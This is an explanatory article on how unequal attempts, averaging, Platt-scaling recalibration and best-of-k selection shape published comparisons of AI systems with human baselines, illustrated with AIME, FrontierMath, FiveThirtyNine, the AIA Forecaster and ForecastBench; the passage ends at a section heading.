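# Unequal effort and post-processing in comparisons of human and AI performance

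## How extra attempts, averaging and recalibration change a score

A parity claim is a claim that an AI system performs at least as well as a named group of people. Researchers have made such claims about forecasters, programmers, doctors and mathematics students. They usually support a parity claim by giving the AI system (the AI arm) and a group of people (the human arm) the same questions and comparing their scores. The human arm's score is the human baseline against which readers judge the AI's score. Such baselines are now common, and *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 of them.

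A published score depends partly on choices the evaluators make. They decide how many attempts each side gets, which attempt counts, whether to merge several answers into one, and whether to adjust the result by a formula before scoring it. They also set the time limits and the tools. The AI gets most of its tools through a scaffold, the program around a model that supplies prompts, repeated calls and checks. Getting a model or a person to perform near the limit of their ability is called elicitation.

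OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports three scores for its model o1 on the AIME, a 15-problem competition for strong American high-school students. The model averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI used the 93% score to compare o1 with people, saying it would place the model among the top 500 students in the country, although students submit only one answer per problem.

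### Averaging

Forecasting has the cleanest arithmetic, because the standard measure there is a simple one. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

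Ensembling means combining several answers to the same question into one, for example by taking the mean or median. Suppose one run of a model puts an event at 60%, another run puts it at 90%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The mean forecast is 75%, with a squared error of 0.0625. The saving of 0.0225 is exactly the variance of the two forecasts, and the same holds for any number $m$ of forecasts with mean $\bar p$:

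$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j-o)^2-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j-\bar p)^2$$

The last term is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. The squared error of an average is therefore at most the average squared error, whatever the outcome and however poor the forecaster. Averaging removes scatter among the runs but not an error that they all share. If all ten runs are biased ten points too high, their mean is too.

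In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of averaging on a system that searches the news and then states a probability. They claim that the system's accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 498 questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. In a survey of the general public on the same questions, with about 49 responses per question, the median response scored 0.1450 and the mean response 0.1586. Switching between median and mean therefore changed this public baseline about three times as much as averaging ten runs changed the AI's score.

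### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts stated probabilities by a formula so that they better match how often events happen. The version that matters most here is Platt scaling, which works on log odds. It takes the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, multiplies it by a constant $a$, may add another constant $b$, and converts the result back to a probability $p'$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

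With $b=0$ this simplifies to $p'=p^a/(p^a+(1-p)^a)$. A multiplier $a$ above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1 and leaves 50% where it is. For example, a multiplier of $\sqrt 3$, about 1.73, raises the log odds of a 70% forecast from 0.847 to 1.468, so the forecast becomes about 81%.

Whether making a forecast more extreme helps depends on the true chance $q$, since the expected Brier score of a forecast $p$ is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. If the event has an 85% chance, moving from 70% to 81% lowers the expected score from 0.150 to about 0.129. If the true chance is 70%, the same move raises it from 0.210 to about 0.223. Platt scaling with a multiplier above 1 therefore improves the scores of a forecaster whose forecasts are usually too close to 50% and worsens those of one who was already well calibrated.

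Language models, or at least the ones Alur and colleagues used, tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. Multiplying the log odds of the averaged forecasts by $\sqrt 3$ improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than averaging had produced. Alur and colleagues took this constant from the literature to avoid tuning it on the test questions, and they credit it to Neyman and Roughgarden. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives a formal justification for stretching an averaged forecast by a fixed factor, but it covers forecasts of real-valued quantities, not probabilities, so applying the factor to log odds is a convention rather than something the paper proves. The worry about tuning was reasonable, since fitting the scaling on a different collection of questions gave a score of 0.1104, a little over half the gain.

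### Best-of-k and selection

Best-of-k means making $k$ attempts and scoring only the best one, or the one a selector picks. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A solver with a 20% chance per try therefore succeeds at least once in five tries 67% of the time. The literature calls the share of problems with at least one success pass@k, or coverage. To estimate it, researchers usually make some larger number $N$ of attempts at a problem, count the $C$ correct ones, and compute

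$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain a correct one. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

The 67% figure is correct only if every problem is equally hard for the solver. If a model always solves two of ten problems and never solves the other eight, its average per try is 20%, and the share it solves is still 20% after five tries or five hundred. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that when difficulty varies across problems, the formula applied to the average success rate gives an upper bound. The actual share can be much lower. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports repeated runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, the research group's benchmark of several hundred very hard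 mathematics problems. One run solved 29%. The formula would predict 94% for eight runs, but eight runs solved 43% and 32 runs solved only 46%.

A correct answer among many attempts is useful only if the user has a way to identify it. Test suites can do this in programming, and proof checkers can in formal mathematics. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, and used unit tests to judge the attempts. The share of issues solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%. They had no such checker for mathematical word problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of their best selection method (among majority votes and learned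 scoring models) rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern. On a set of hard problems, going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, while the accuracy of the selected answer stayed at about 38%.

Adding more attempts eventually stops improving a majority vote because the vote converges on the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts will then almost never be right. If the wrong answers are scattered instead, the right answer will win nearly every vote. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Taking the majority vote raised the score to 45%, while counting a problem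 as solved if any of the same attempts was right raised it to 88%.

Using a language model to choose among several forecasts may improve accuracy very little. When Alur and colleagues had one choose the best of ten forecasts, the Brier score was 0.1191, compared with 0.1199 without selection.

### An identity for the gap

All of these techniques, and any others that work through extra attempts, selection or post-processing (anything done to answers after they are produced and before scoring), fit one piece of bookkeeping. Call the improvement they bring to an arm its processing gain. Each published score is then a raw score plus a processing gain, and subtracting the human score from the AI score gives, for measures where higher is better,

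$$\text{observed gap}=(\text{raw AI}-\text{raw human})+(\text{AI gain}-\text{human gain})$$

The signs flip for Brier scores, because lower scores are better. On the AIME, processing raised o1's score from 74 to 93, while the students' processing gain was zero, so the second bracket, the difference in processing gains, accounted for 19 points of any gap between them.

The identity is true by definition, so any result from it depends on which score counts as raw. The natural convention is to use the score from one attempt under the study's ordinary scaffold, but attempts can differ in effort. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the benchmark's hardest tier, and the same 38% for the standard GPT-5.4 with ten tries. Equal help also doesn't guarantee equal gains, and unequal gains need not mean the protocol is flawed, because the arms themselves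 can differ. Even in a matched comparison, where both arms get the same kind of help and equivalent budgets, averaging will do more for an arm whose answers vary than for one whose answers all agree.

### The human score moves too

Human scores are just as sensitive to these choices as AI scores. In 2025, Epoch AI held a FrontierMath contest at MIT for about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, split into eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems, or under twelve minutes a problem, with internet access but no generative AI. The teams solved 19% of the problems on average, while about 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, with one attempt per problem, solved about 22%.

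The model was either 3 points ahead of the average team or 13 points behind all the teams combined. In the terms of the identity, the raw gap is +3, and counting a problem as solved when any team solved it gives the human arm a processing gain of 16. These differences amount to only a few problems, since the model solved five, the average team between four and five, and all the teams together eight. In Epoch's view, the right baseline depends on what one wants to measure. It compared the 35% to a pass@8 and thought it too generous to the humans, because the model had a single try. It also thought the 19% somewhat harsh, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields, and it put the fair figure for the contest at about 20–30%.

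The obvious counterpart would be to give o4-mini eight tries at the same 23 problems. GPT-5 gained 14 points from eight runs on the full benchmark, which suggests that the effect could be of similar size, though that is a different model on different problems. All of these FrontierMath figures predate the June 2026 update, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

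A human score can also pool several people's results without its label making that clear. The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, lists a human panel at 100%. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that this means at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, solved at least part of each task. The post puts the average participant at 53% or lower. A change of baseline had a much smaller effect on the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a switch from the second-best player on each level to the median player, which, together with a change to the scoring cap, raised scores by only about half a point.

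### Two questions a comparison may ask

The right choice among these numbers depends partly on the question, and comparisons of people with AI tend to treat two different questions as one.

To compare the ability of humans and AI under like conditions, a study gives both sides the same number of attempts, the same information, equivalent time and tools, and the same post-processing. To compare the results they deliver in actual use, it gives each side whatever it would have in practice. For example, if a company sells forecasts made by averaging ten runs and then recalibrating the result, the AI's score should include both steps. Doctors' scores should likewise include the benefit of looking things up and consulting colleagues, if they normally do so.

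ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar distinction between models. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% under a standard scaffold used for every provider. Its best score was 99.9% under a scaffold that keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, features that OpenAI designed for the model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels. It treats a third set-up, in which the model could also write and run its own code, as a test of the model and its tools combined, because the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

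For the FrontierMath contest, a like-conditions comparison would match one run of o4-mini with one team, or eight runs with eight teams. An as-used comparison would depend on who would otherwise do the mathematics, which could be a single team with an afternoon to work or a larger group in which any member might supply the solution.

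## Forecasting: recalibrating the AI's probabilities but not the humans'

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, announced a forecasting bot named FiveThirtyNine. The bot used a chain of prompts around OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for news articles, list reasons an event might or might not happen, and estimate its probability. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) called the bot superhuman in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, arguing that it forecast about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters and that such crowds are mostly superhuman themselves.

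The evidence came from 177 questions on Metaculus, a website that collects people's forecasts of public events and combines them into a crowd forecast. The announcement gives an accuracy of 87.7% for the bot, plus or minus 1.4 points, and 87.0% for the crowd, without defining accuracy. The team's technical report gives Brier scores, which are more informative. The bot scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after it, while the crowd scored 0.0952 with no scaling. Recalibration therefore moved the bot from 0.0047 behind the crowd to 0.0018 ahead.

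In the identity above, the AI's processing gain from recalibration was 0.0065 and the crowd's was zero, because the team did not rescale the crowd's forecasts. An improvement of 0.0018 in the crowd's score, less than a third of the AI's gain, would have erased the AI's lead. The team's results don't show whether recalibration would have improved the crowd's score that much.

The way the forecasts were averaged probably favoured the people. According to a passage of the technical report quoted by a commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the announcement, the team sampled five forecasts per question and averaged the metrics across them. The natural reading is that the bot's score is the average score of five separate forecasts, whereas the crowd's is the score of one combined forecast. Averaging the bot's five forecasts before scoring could only have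 helped its raw Brier score.

### The same-treatment test

Within days, FutureSearch published a critique by Nikos Bosse and three colleagues, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024). It suggested that a fair criterion for superhuman performance might be whether the AI would still beat the crowd if the human forecasts went through the same post-processing. FutureSearch builds AI forecasting systems, and the post opens by disclosing that a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would make much of the company's work obsolete. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the post's factual claims, but anyone with both sets of forecasts can run the test.

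The post also covers three other papers from 2024, which have different faults. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median of twelve language models with a human crowd, so both sides benefited from pooling. But they had only 31 questions, and they counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. By this standard, someone who answered 50% to every question, scoring 0.25, would have been equivalent to the human crowd, which scored 0.19. Halawi and colleagues reported 0.179 for their system and 0.149 for the crowd. FutureSearch thought their methods serious and objected mainly to the summary's claim that the system "nears" the crowd. Hsieh and colleagues compared human forecasts from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts from some later date, relying on a search filter to hide the news in between.

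### Leakage and replication are separate problems

FiveThirtyNine's critics also raised two objections unrelated to recalibration. The first is leakage. The 177 questions had already resolved when the team ran the bot, so this was a backtest, in which researchers try to limit a system to information available at an earlier date.

A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong copy of the announcement, tried a search related to one of the questions, whether Israel would attack Iran. With results limited to dates before October 2023, Google's first hit was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 2024. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that Phan's team filtered out articles that obviously contained later information, but they consider the filter imperfect. It will miss some leaks, and it will also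 discard updated articles whose original versions might have misled a forecaster at the time, which makes the task easier. A present-day search engine may also rank old articles higher because later events made them important, and filtering articles by their text can't correct that.

Answers can also reach the model through its training data. The team assumed that GPT-4o's training data contained nothing after October 2023. Danny Halawi, lead author of the earlier forecasting paper, pointed out that the model could name the person who had become Speaker of the US House at the end of that month, and the Metaculus data included a question on that subject.

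Leakage improves the AI's raw score, so rescaling the crowd's forecasts would not remove its effect. Leakage could also increase the gain from Platt scaling, because a model that gives a leaked answer only partial weight will produce probabilities too close to 50%, which the scaling then corrects.

The second objection is that the bot's performance failed to replicate. Halawi ran the team's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023, and got a Brier score of 0.195 against the crowd's 0.141. That 0.054 deficit is about eight times what Platt scaling had gained on the original questions. Halawi announced the result on social media, and one LessWrong commenter wanted somebody else to check it before trusting it. If the result is right, though, unequal recalibration was the smaller of the bot's problems, even though it decided the order of two close scores on the original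 questions.

### The AIA Forecaster, step by step

In November 2025, Alur and colleagues described a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It can be examined more closely because they published scores for its separate stages. Their 498 questions come from ForecastBench, a benchmark with a running leaderboard. AI models have since probably matched superforecasters on that leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

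The system starts with ten independent runs of a model, OpenAI's o3 by default. Each run chooses its own news searches and produces a forecast with its reasoning. A supervisor, which is another call to a language model, then reads the reasoning from all ten runs and looks for disagreements, for instance over how often such events happen. It runs further searches to settle them, then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in it. The system uses the new forecast if the rating is high and otherwise keeps the mean of the original ten. Finally, it applies Platt scaling with the multiplier $\sqrt 3$.

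| Stage | Brier score | Compared with the superforecasters' 0.1110 |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.1182 to 0.1199 | 0.0072 to 0.0089 behind |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 | 0.0030 behind |
| Supervisor's forecast | 0.1125 | 0.0015 behind |
| Complete system, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.0034 ahead |

As with FiveThirtyNine, the AI trailed until the final recalibration. But Alur and colleagues claim only statistical parity, and a test that resamples the questions gives p = 0.15 for the system's lead. The AI's deficit before scaling, 0.0015 or 0.0030, might well have been statistically indistinguishable from zero too, although they report no test of the unscaled forecasts. So the parity claim may not depend on the scaling, even though the scaling changed which score was better. With 498 questions, failing to find a difference is also fairly weak evidence that there is none.

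The experiment that isolates Platt scaling applies it to the plain mean, which moves the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The complete system, which is supposed to scale the supervisor's better forecast, also scores 0.1076, so the stages in the table do not simply build on one another. Perhaps the supervisor's improvement disappears after scaling, or perhaps one of the two figures is mislabeled. The table gives a range for a single forecast because two experiments each picked one forecast per question at random and got 0.1182 and 0.1199. The random choice of runs can therefore move a score by half the size of the final lead, and the significance test does not account for this variation.

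The AI's lead also depends on how its forecasts are corrected. With Platt scaling fitted on a different collection of questions, the AI would score 0.1104 and lead by only 0.0006. It would fall behind with two other corrections fitted on that collection, isotonic regression (0.1134), which fits a rising step function from stated to corrected probabilities, and linear regression (0.1125). Alur and colleagues chose the multiplier in advance but compared the methods of correction on the same 498 questions, which leaves some room for choosing a method that happened to do well on them. An updated snapshot of the benchmark with 602 questions gave a similar result for the complete system, 0.1099 against 0.1152 (p = 0.09).

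The human score also involves some processing, since it is based on the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question, and never fewer than three. A commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier article about ForecastBench, argued that comparing one model's forecast with a crowd's median is unfair to the model. Using ten runs against about eight people largely addresses that objection, though averaging probably still helps the people more, because they are likely to disagree more than runs of a single model do. Using the median instead of the mean also helped the superforecasters slightly. The mean of their forecasts scored 0.1123, which would have nearly tied them with the supervisor's unscaled 0.1125.

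Leakage is a smaller concern here than with FiveThirtyNine, though the 498-question test is also a backtest. Alur and colleagues had a language model flag search results that gave away later events, checked a sample by hand, and estimated that about 1.65% of results leaked. Replacing the forecast with 50% for every question that had five or more flags worsened the score of an unscaled version of the system from 0.1159 to 0.1166, a change one-fifth the size of the final lead. The flags would not catch the subtler effect of search rankings.

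Even with scaling, the complete system did worse than the market price on one set of 1,610 questions from a liquid prediction market, where many people trade on the outcome. The system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106 (lower is better).

### Rescaling both sides

Alur and colleagues also ran the comparison that FutureSearch had asked for. Citing its post, they write that a fair comparison arguably requires scaling the superforecasters' predictions too, and they plotted both sides' Brier scores over a range of multipliers. The superforecasters did best with a multiplier of 1.72, almost exactly the $\sqrt 3$ (about 1.73) that the AI already used, but the AI still scored better. The AI's best multiplier would have been 2.27.

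The paper does not give the remaining gap as a number, but its other figures limit the range, assuming that the plot covers the same 498 questions as the rest of that analysis. The superforecasters score 0.1110 without scaling (lower is better), so they must score below that with their best multiplier, 1.72. They must also score above 0.1076, the AI's score, because the AI remains ahead. Scaling both sides therefore leaves the AI with a lead greater than zero but smaller than the published 0.0034. This comparison slightly favours the superforecasters, because their multiplier was the best one for these questions, while the AI's came from outside this set.

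The superforecasters are ahead by 0.0015 to 0.0030 if neither side gets Platt scaling, but the AI is ahead if both do. The order changes because the AI gained 0.0064 from scaling, measured from its plain mean, while the superforecasters gained less than 0.0034.

The two results are compatible because a Brier score rewards both separating the events that will happen from those that will not and assigning them the right probabilities. Platt scaling with a positive multiplier never changes the order of the forecasts, so it can improve only the second. The AI's forecasts apparently separated the events at least as well as the superforecasters' did, but their probabilities were further from the right scale. The scaled comparison is relevant to a user who will apply the correction anyway, and the unscaled one to somebody asking who states better probabilities unaided. Both leads are too small to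 treat as more than ties, especially as Alur and colleagues give no significance test for either.

### Why a crowd's forecasts also gain

Superforecasters benefit from a multiplier of 1.72, despite their reputation for good calibration, because their forecasts are pooled. Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% is called extremizing, and researchers studied it in human crowds well before language models could forecast. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) summarise this research in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, including two reasons for extremizing that Baron and colleagues gave in 2014.

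Averaging forecasts pulls them towards the middle partly because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two people misjudge it by equal amounts in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, so that one answers 99% and the other 81%. Their mean is only 90%, because the person who errs upwards can be at most 5 points too high, while the other can be much further off. The median mostly avoids this problem, which may be why it beat the mean for both the superforecasters and the general public.

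The other reason applies to medians too. Suppose an event starts at 50% and two people each learn something different that raises their estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, somebody who knew both would multiply the odds, getting 49 to 9, or about 84%. The mean and the median of the two forecasts are both 70%, so the pooled forecast is too cautious even though each person is well calibrated given what they know.

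The correct adjustment in this example is to multiply the log odds by 2. The multiplier would be $k$ for $k$ people with independent evidence, and 1 if they had all read the same article. The best multiplier therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that a weighted average of forecasts can need recalibration even when every forecast in it is calibrated. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues proposed a model in which a single parameter sets how far to extremize, and they later tied the appropriate amount to the diversity of the forecasters' information. Neyman and Roughgarden's $\sqrt 3$ comes from the same line of work and has the limits already described.

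This argument supports extremizing a human crowd at least as strongly as it supports extremizing an AI's averaged runs. Ten runs of one model share their training and much of their evidence, even if their searches differ. The case for scaling the AI rests more on its habit of hedging. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a swimming record would survive the next month. The model worked out a better than 99% chance that it would survive any given week, then settled on 97% to allow for unlikely events. Platt scaling with $\sqrt 3$ turns 97% into 99.8%. (The Paris Olympics fell within that month, so some caution was reasonable.)

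### When scaling helps and when it hurts

A fixed multiplier can also make forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same $\sqrt 3$ to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The paper shares an author with the AIA Forecaster report and comes partly from the same Bridgewater group, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the worse score. The significance tests compare the team's new method with each alternative, not scaled forecasts with unscaled ones, so the increase could be due to chance.

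The most obvious difference from the earlier study is the input. The starting score of 0.1517 belongs to a single run per question, although one passage of the paper describes the scaled forecasts as ensemble means. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1417. Stretching a single run's forecast also stretches the random error that averaging would have reduced. The model and questions also differed. The prompt told GPT-5.1 to be well calibrated and warned that scoring would penalise overconfidence, so it may have hedged, leaving less to correct. Yuan and colleagues do not report a scaled score for the ten-run mean, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

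The formula also has a weakness when it has a multiplier but no added constant, because it then treats 50% as the neutral point. Suppose an event has a base rate of 20%, and two people each have independent evidence that raises it to 40%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 8/3, so together they raise the probability to 64%. A multiplier of 2 moves the forecast in the wrong direction, from 40% to 31%.

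Questions with several possible answers have the same problem. If three candidates each have a one-third chance, a multiplier of $\sqrt 3$ lowers each to about 23%, so the three probabilities add up to 69% when they should add up to 100%. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, scaling increased violations of this rule by 28%, on a measure that also covers the probabilities of an event and its opposite.

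Fitting the multiplier and the constant to data avoids some of this, and the gain then depends mostly on how poor the original probabilities were. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports results for seven models, each with its own fitted Platt scaling. Scaling lowered Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models not trained for the task, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the three that were. The best trained model still scored better after scaling, at 0.171 against 0.200 for Claude Opus 5. But comparing unscaled scores would have made the advantage of training look larger by 0.07 to 0.10, which is many times the margins between the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters.

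Rescaling a model's outputs can greatly improve its score without making its forecasts skillful. In *Change My View?* (2026), two Llama models predicted whether an online discussion would end with someone acknowledging that they had changed their mind. Rescaling improved the larger model's Brier score from 0.312 to 0.238 and the smaller one's from 0.282 to 0.236, which cut the smaller model's lead from 0.030 to 0.002. But both models still did slightly worse than the study's reference forecast, which scored about 0.231, judging from the reported skill scores.

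Fitted scaling can make results look better than they should if the data used for fitting overlaps with the test data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes fitting the correction for each forecast on all the other forecasts. Some of those concern the same underlying question at a different date, so the paper warns that its calibration results may be optimistic. The same caution applies to the superforecasters' multiplier of 1.72, which was derived from the same questions it was scored on.

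*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses the same-treatment test as a routine control. The study combines a language model's forecasts with existing outside forecasts, then compares the combination with the outside forecasts after giving them their own Platt scaling, fitted only to earlier questions and without any input from the language model. On 4,974 questions, the combination scored better than the rescaled outside forecasts (0.0732 against 0.0757), so recalibrating the outside forecasts alone does not account for the combination's advantage.

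## Forecasting: two running contests with different rules for the human side

The parity claims for FiveThirtyNine and the AIA Forecaster came from backtests, which carry a risk of leakage. Two running contests, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, avoid this risk by using questions about events that have not happened yet. Developers can enter AI systems with almost any tools and processing. In summer 2026, the best entries in both contests were roughly level with expert forecasters.

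The two contests differ much more on the human side than on the AI side. ForecastBench compares each new AI system with forecasts that a group of superforecasters made in July 2024. In FutureEval, ten experienced forecasters answer the same questions as the bots, over the same few days.

### A human baseline from July 2024

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. Every two weeks the organisers release a set of market and dataset questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd has already estimated the event's probability. Dataset questions come from templates applied to public statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by some date. Each dataset question asks for up to eight probabilities, for dates between a week and ten years ahead.

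In the 2024 round, people got a sample of 200 questions from the AI systems' set. The organisers prepared the sample ten days before the deadline to leave time for the survey, while AI teams received their questions 24 hours ahead. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part, and the organisers scored their median forecast on each question. These median forecasts were more accurate than those of the best language model of the time (p < 0.001).

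The leaderboard still uses those forecasts. Systems entered in 2026 answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would partly depend on who got easier ones. For market questions, the institute therefore subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day of the deadline. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores from the benchmark's public data and code. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, which is negative because they did better than the market.

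For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute fits a two-way fixed-effects model, according to *How well can large language models predict the future*. The model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. The 2024 superforecasters and a 2026 system answered no questions in common, so the model can link them only through other entries that took part in several rounds. The overall score is the plain average of the scores on the two question types, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

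The institute then converts the result to a scale that it introduced in March 2026 and calls the Brier Index:

$$\text{Brier Index}=100\,(1-\sqrt{B})$$

Here $B$ is the Brier score. A forecaster who always answers 50% has an index of 50, and a perfect forecaster has an index of 100. For market questions, $B$ is the adjusted score plus the market's average squared error across the whole benchmark. That average rose by 37% between April and August 2026 as harder questions were added, so the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. The shift applies to every entry and does not change the ranking, but anyone comparing the two dates would wrongly see a decline in human skill.

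### The July 2026 announcement

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters what it finds and collects forecasts from an ensemble of models. Another model then reads the reasoning and produces the final forecast.

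The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the tested direction about 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. None of these p-values is good evidence of a difference, but they are not evidence of equality either, because a test could easily give a p-value of 0.14 when there is a real gap.

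Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions in some ways the better test of human-like forecasting, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

Parity came sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute had expected. Its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* had extrapolated a parity date of May 2027, though the 95% interval began in April 2026.

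The institute cautioned in its announcement that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical method for comparing AI forecasts with them becomes less reliable over time, and that scores may change as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the institute thought the results fitted parity better than AI superiority. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

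### What the superforecasters had to do without

The most detailed criticism came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. An AI system that matched superforecasters would threaten the company's main product, but readers can check many of Good Judgment's claims against the benchmark's documents.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that "parity" here means matching two-year-old forecasts by individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that these forecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people answering each one. A basic Good Judgment contract provides at least 16, along with structured aggregation and the chance to revise. The company also points out that the sources and format of the dataset questions are now public,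 so developers can prepare for them, while the superforecasters had to answer without preparation.

Most of this concerns how superforecasters perform in practice. Taking the median of eight forecasts already improves the human result somewhat, but it leaves out any gain from discussion, revision and a larger crowd. Good Judgment cites research in which teams consistently outperformed individuals, but it does not estimate how much teamwork would help on ForecastBench.

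The baseline's age may also bias the comparison, because the 2024 questions may have suited the people who answered them. Dominus found that forecasters tend to improve most on the market's forecasts when the market is least certain, so a set with many uncertain questions would make whoever answered it look better. Reweighting the superforecasters' market questions to resemble the full pool moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour. This check does not cover dataset questions, where the adjustment relies on a longer chain of assumptions.

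### Naming the best of many entries

The superforecasters attempted the benchmark once, while AI developers can keep submitting new systems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster's survey response, which predicted that with enough evaluations "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." This is the same effect as in best-of-k scoring, except that the best result comes from many systems instead of many attempts.

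A small amount of luck could explain Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. Dominus puts Cassi's adjusted market score at −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. Its lead is therefore 0.0047, while the interval implies a standard error of about 0.009. If two equally good systems had independent errors of that size, the one that came out ahead would look better than it really is by 0.56 standard errors on average, or 0.005, which is about the size of Cassi's lead. The effect is weaker when systems make some of the same errors, as those answering the same questions tend to do, and most entries score well below the top. But Dominus counted 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test, far more than the two in this example.

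Dominus argues that Cassi's result needs no correction for those 527 tests, because the institute had singled out the system weeks before the reanalysis, so the search did not select it. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute chose it for its position on the same leaderboard, presumably on many of the same questions.

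Early leads have faded before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and ranks new systems after about ten days. Good Judgment reports that three of the four had fallen below them by mid-April. In July, the institute counted 17 entries above the superforecasters on that leaderboard and cited an analysis suggesting that the early rankings are fairly stable. Luck is a less likely explanation for 17 entries than for one, although it probably affects entries from the same developer in similar ways.

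### Market prices in the prompt

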